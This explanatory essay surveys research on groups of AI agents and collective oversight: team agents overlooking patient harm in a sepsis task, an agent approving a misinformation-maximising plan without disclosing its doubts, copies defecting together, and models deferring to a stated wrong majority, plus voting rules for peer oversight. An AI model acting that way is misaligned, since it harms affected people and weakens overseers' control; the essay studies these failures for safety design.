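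In the transcripts, agents in teams less often tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it, which may explain why teams scored lower. Across the sepsis runs, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This is a correlation, and on the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The coders were also following the manager's instructions to work on one module each.

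The safety score leaves out cost. A program that missed more cases also cost less, and the researchers treated the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. Their results therefore show that organising agents into a team changes what they decide, but whether that change is a failure depends on accepting the single agent's balance as the standard. That standard is easy to accept for sepsis, which is fatal if untreated in this task.

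Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had already observed in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one case, an agent asked another to approve a plan that maximised misinformation. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

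Shen and colleagues found that the gap depends on the model. Moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 almost closed it for consulting proposals and the sepsis task, but left it unchanged for news recommendations. They found no general gap for two GPT models, one of which scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. Training individual agents better may therefore help their teams too, though later Claude models still had large gaps in Srinivasan and colleagues' version of the sepsis task.

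Part of the dispute is about what counts as a well-behaved agent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment does not carry over from agents to groups, but concedes that no study has first shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. One could say that an agent that ignores a danger because it has colleagues was never well behaved. That would preserve the principle that well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group, but it would not help a company that tests its agents one at a time, because the fault appears only when an agent is with others.

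### Copies that make the same mistake

If five overseers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, only one fault in 100,000 will get past all five. But if the overseers are copies of one model, and half of each one's misses are faults that no copy can recognise, at least 5% of faults will get past the group, however many copies it contains.

Anthropic has found that copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When each agent in a group could build anything impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those working on similar projects ran into similar failures. The simultaneous defection in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma fits this pattern. If one of the five overseers stops checking, the other four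 can respond and still protect the platform in the meantime, but no one can do so if all five decide to stop on the same day.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. The five overseers work for different teams, which should make them somewhat less alike, but an alarm that reaches all of them at once puts them in the same situation.

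A group of agents may also fail to use information that only one of them has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four favoured the wrong option, while facts held by single agents favoured the right one. An agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. An overseer could be outvoted in the same way if it were the only one to have seen the decisive log entry.

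Working together has advantages too. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws while sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. They found 266, compared with 21 for agents working separately on assigned code. The comparison was not fair, because the group used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, which suggests that it would be useful to keep some overseers outside the group.

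### What changes as a group grows

Most studies compare one agent with a group of fixed size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the size from two agents to many thousands. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. To simulate large groups, they measured how likely a model was to pick each word for each possible memory.

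GPT-4o had no clear preference between one pair of words at the start, but groups of three settled on one particular word 60% of the time. This rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100, and 100% for groups of 1,000. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred one word of another pair, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

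Overseers face a similar choice when they settle on a convention, such as whether to accept a summary or require the full log. Three agents in a trial could settle on the stricter convention fairly often, while a hundred copies of the same model would always adopt the looser one. But this is an analogy, as Flint and colleagues studied only words, used older models and never mixed models in a group. They use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, which need not conflict with human values.

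The opinions a group's members start with can matter as much as the group's size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that if enough members hold an opinion at the outset, the group can settle on it even when it would not have done so from an even split. This effect also depended on the model, and for one of the opinion pairs it did not occur with Llama 3.1 8B.

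### Colleagues that existed only in the prompt

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), Shehata and Li asked whether merely telling a model it has colleagues makes it less careful. The model had to find an identifier by connecting three facts scattered through a long log. The prompt always included a wrong identifier, labelled as an unverified guess. In some conditions it also named other AI models that would review the answer, although none took part.

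Prompts that named one reviewer included no opinion from that reviewer, while prompts that named two or more included a statement that the reviewers had already agreed on the wrong identifier. The table shows the share of correct answers when the surrounding text came from software bug reports.

| Model | No reviewers | One, no opinion | Two, agreed | Five, agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
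| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |

These results look more like deference to a stated majority than a "bystander effect". One silent reviewer made little difference in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. The exception was GPT-5.4 with text from chat conversations, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. In most cases, the large drop came only when the reviewers agreed on a wrong answer. Accuracy was also usually higher with five reviewers than with two, whereas more reviewers should have made the models less careful if they were leaving the work to others.

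That is still a problem for overseers that can read one another's verdicts before giving their own. GPT-5.4 often cited much of the evidence for the right identifier and then gave the wrong one. A company could avoid this by hiding all verdicts until every overseer has submitted its own. Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong answer, so the choice of model matters. But the models were only told that the reviewers agreed, so the study cannot show how they would treat colleagues that gave reasons or could be wrong in different ways.

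### Giving several agents the power to prevent harm

Another approach divides up decisions so that the group can tolerate some bad members. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent could have guaranteed safety whatever the others did. A procedure has peer *k*-oversight if every harmful outcome it allows has at least *k* responsible agents.

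Suppose three agents vote in turn on a faulty change, and each sees the earlier votes. The table lists every way the fault can go live under two voting rules.

| Rule | Votes | Agents that could have prevented it alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | Yes, yes, yes | All three |
| Two must approve | Yes, yes, either | None |
| Two must approve | Yes, no, yes | The third |
| Two must approve | No, yes, yes | The second and third |

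The worst case determines *k*. Requiring all three votes gives 3-oversight, but requiring only two gives none. Once two agents have approved, the third can do nothing, and neither of the first two could have guaranteed safety alone.

With *k*-oversight, *k* − 1 rogue agents cannot force a harmful outcome, even if they work together. On any path to harm, at least one of the other agents will at some point be able to stop it, so the harm cannot happen if the honest agents always do so when they can. Under the unanimous rule, two rogue agents cannot get a faulty change past an honest third.

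The measure leaves out some useful protection. Majority voting has no *k*-oversight, yet it stops a single rogue agent as long as the other two read the change properly. The measure also covers only the harms that a company lists. The unanimous rule lets one rogue agent block every useful change, and if the company counts that as a harm, the rule no longer provides any oversight against it.

Adding agents does not necessarily increase *k*. In one of Mohsen and Naumov's examples, six factories take turns to release waste, and each can choose between two of three lakes. A lake's fish die if four factories use it. Three agents that each decide for two factories provide 2-oversight, and so do two agents that each decide for three. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions achieves *k*-oversight, *k* agents are enough. They also give an efficient method for finding such a division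 or showing that none exists.

### Whether shared responsibility weakens the motive to act

Jiang and Naumov treat the same property as a defect. If two factories can each save the fish in a river by not polluting it, both are responsible when the fish die. Each may have polluted expecting the other to hold back, and can blame the other afterwards. Naumov co-wrote both papers, which use the same definition of responsibility but reach opposite conclusions about whether several agents should be responsible for the same outcome.

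The two views are compatible, because *k*-oversight concerns what agents are able to do and diffusion of responsibility concerns what they will do. Suppose a single overseer with the power to block a faulty change fails to do so 10% of the time. Two such overseers are safer only if the chance that both fail on the same change is below 10%. If their failures are independent, each can fail up to about 32% of the time before the pair becomes less safe than the single overseer. With five overseers, each can fail up to about 63% of the time. Independent overseers can therefore become much less careful and still be safer as a group. But if they always fail together, any loss of care makes the group less safe than the single overseer.

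In the volunteer's dilemma, self-interested agents are less careful as a group, since one agent alone would always report but five sometimes all stay silent. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence about cooperative agents. In one version of the sepsis task, they told all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any problem, wherever it came from, but this did not reliably close the gap with single agents. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better for most models. The most reliable arrangement also had the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements.

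This suggests that the company could make one overseer answerable for each change and still let the others block it. Mohsen and Naumov's guarantee would hold, and no agent could assume that the job belonged to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this combination, and the answerable overseer might be less careful because others can also block a change.

### Comparing a group with its members

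An experimenter could test whether choosing good agents is enough by predicting a group's performance from tests of its members and then running the group. The experimenter should plant faults hard enough to find that an overseer working alone catches about half of them. If five overseers worked as hard together as they did alone, and made independent mistakes, they would catch about 97% of the faults between them.

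The experimenter would run groups of two, five and 20, some with copies of one model and some with a mixture. In some groups, every overseer would be responsible for each change. In others, only one would be, and in some of those the rest could block the change. If a group fell short of the prediction, the experimenter could use the logs to find out why. If agents read as carefully as they did alone but missed the same faults, the company should mix models. If each agent read less than it did alone, the company should make one agent responsible. If agents found faults but approved the changes after seeing their colleagues' votes, the company should hide the votes. In a separate condition, the experimenter could add a human supervisor of known reliability to test whether agents stop asking for approval once a colleague has gone ahead without it.

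Each agent should also take a second individual test, alongside scripted colleagues that sometimes approve faulty changes. If the results predicted how real groups performed, a company could still select its overseers one at a time using this test. If the ranking of models kept changing with the size or mix of the group, the company would have to test the exact group it planned to use, and retest it whenever it added an agent or replaced a model.
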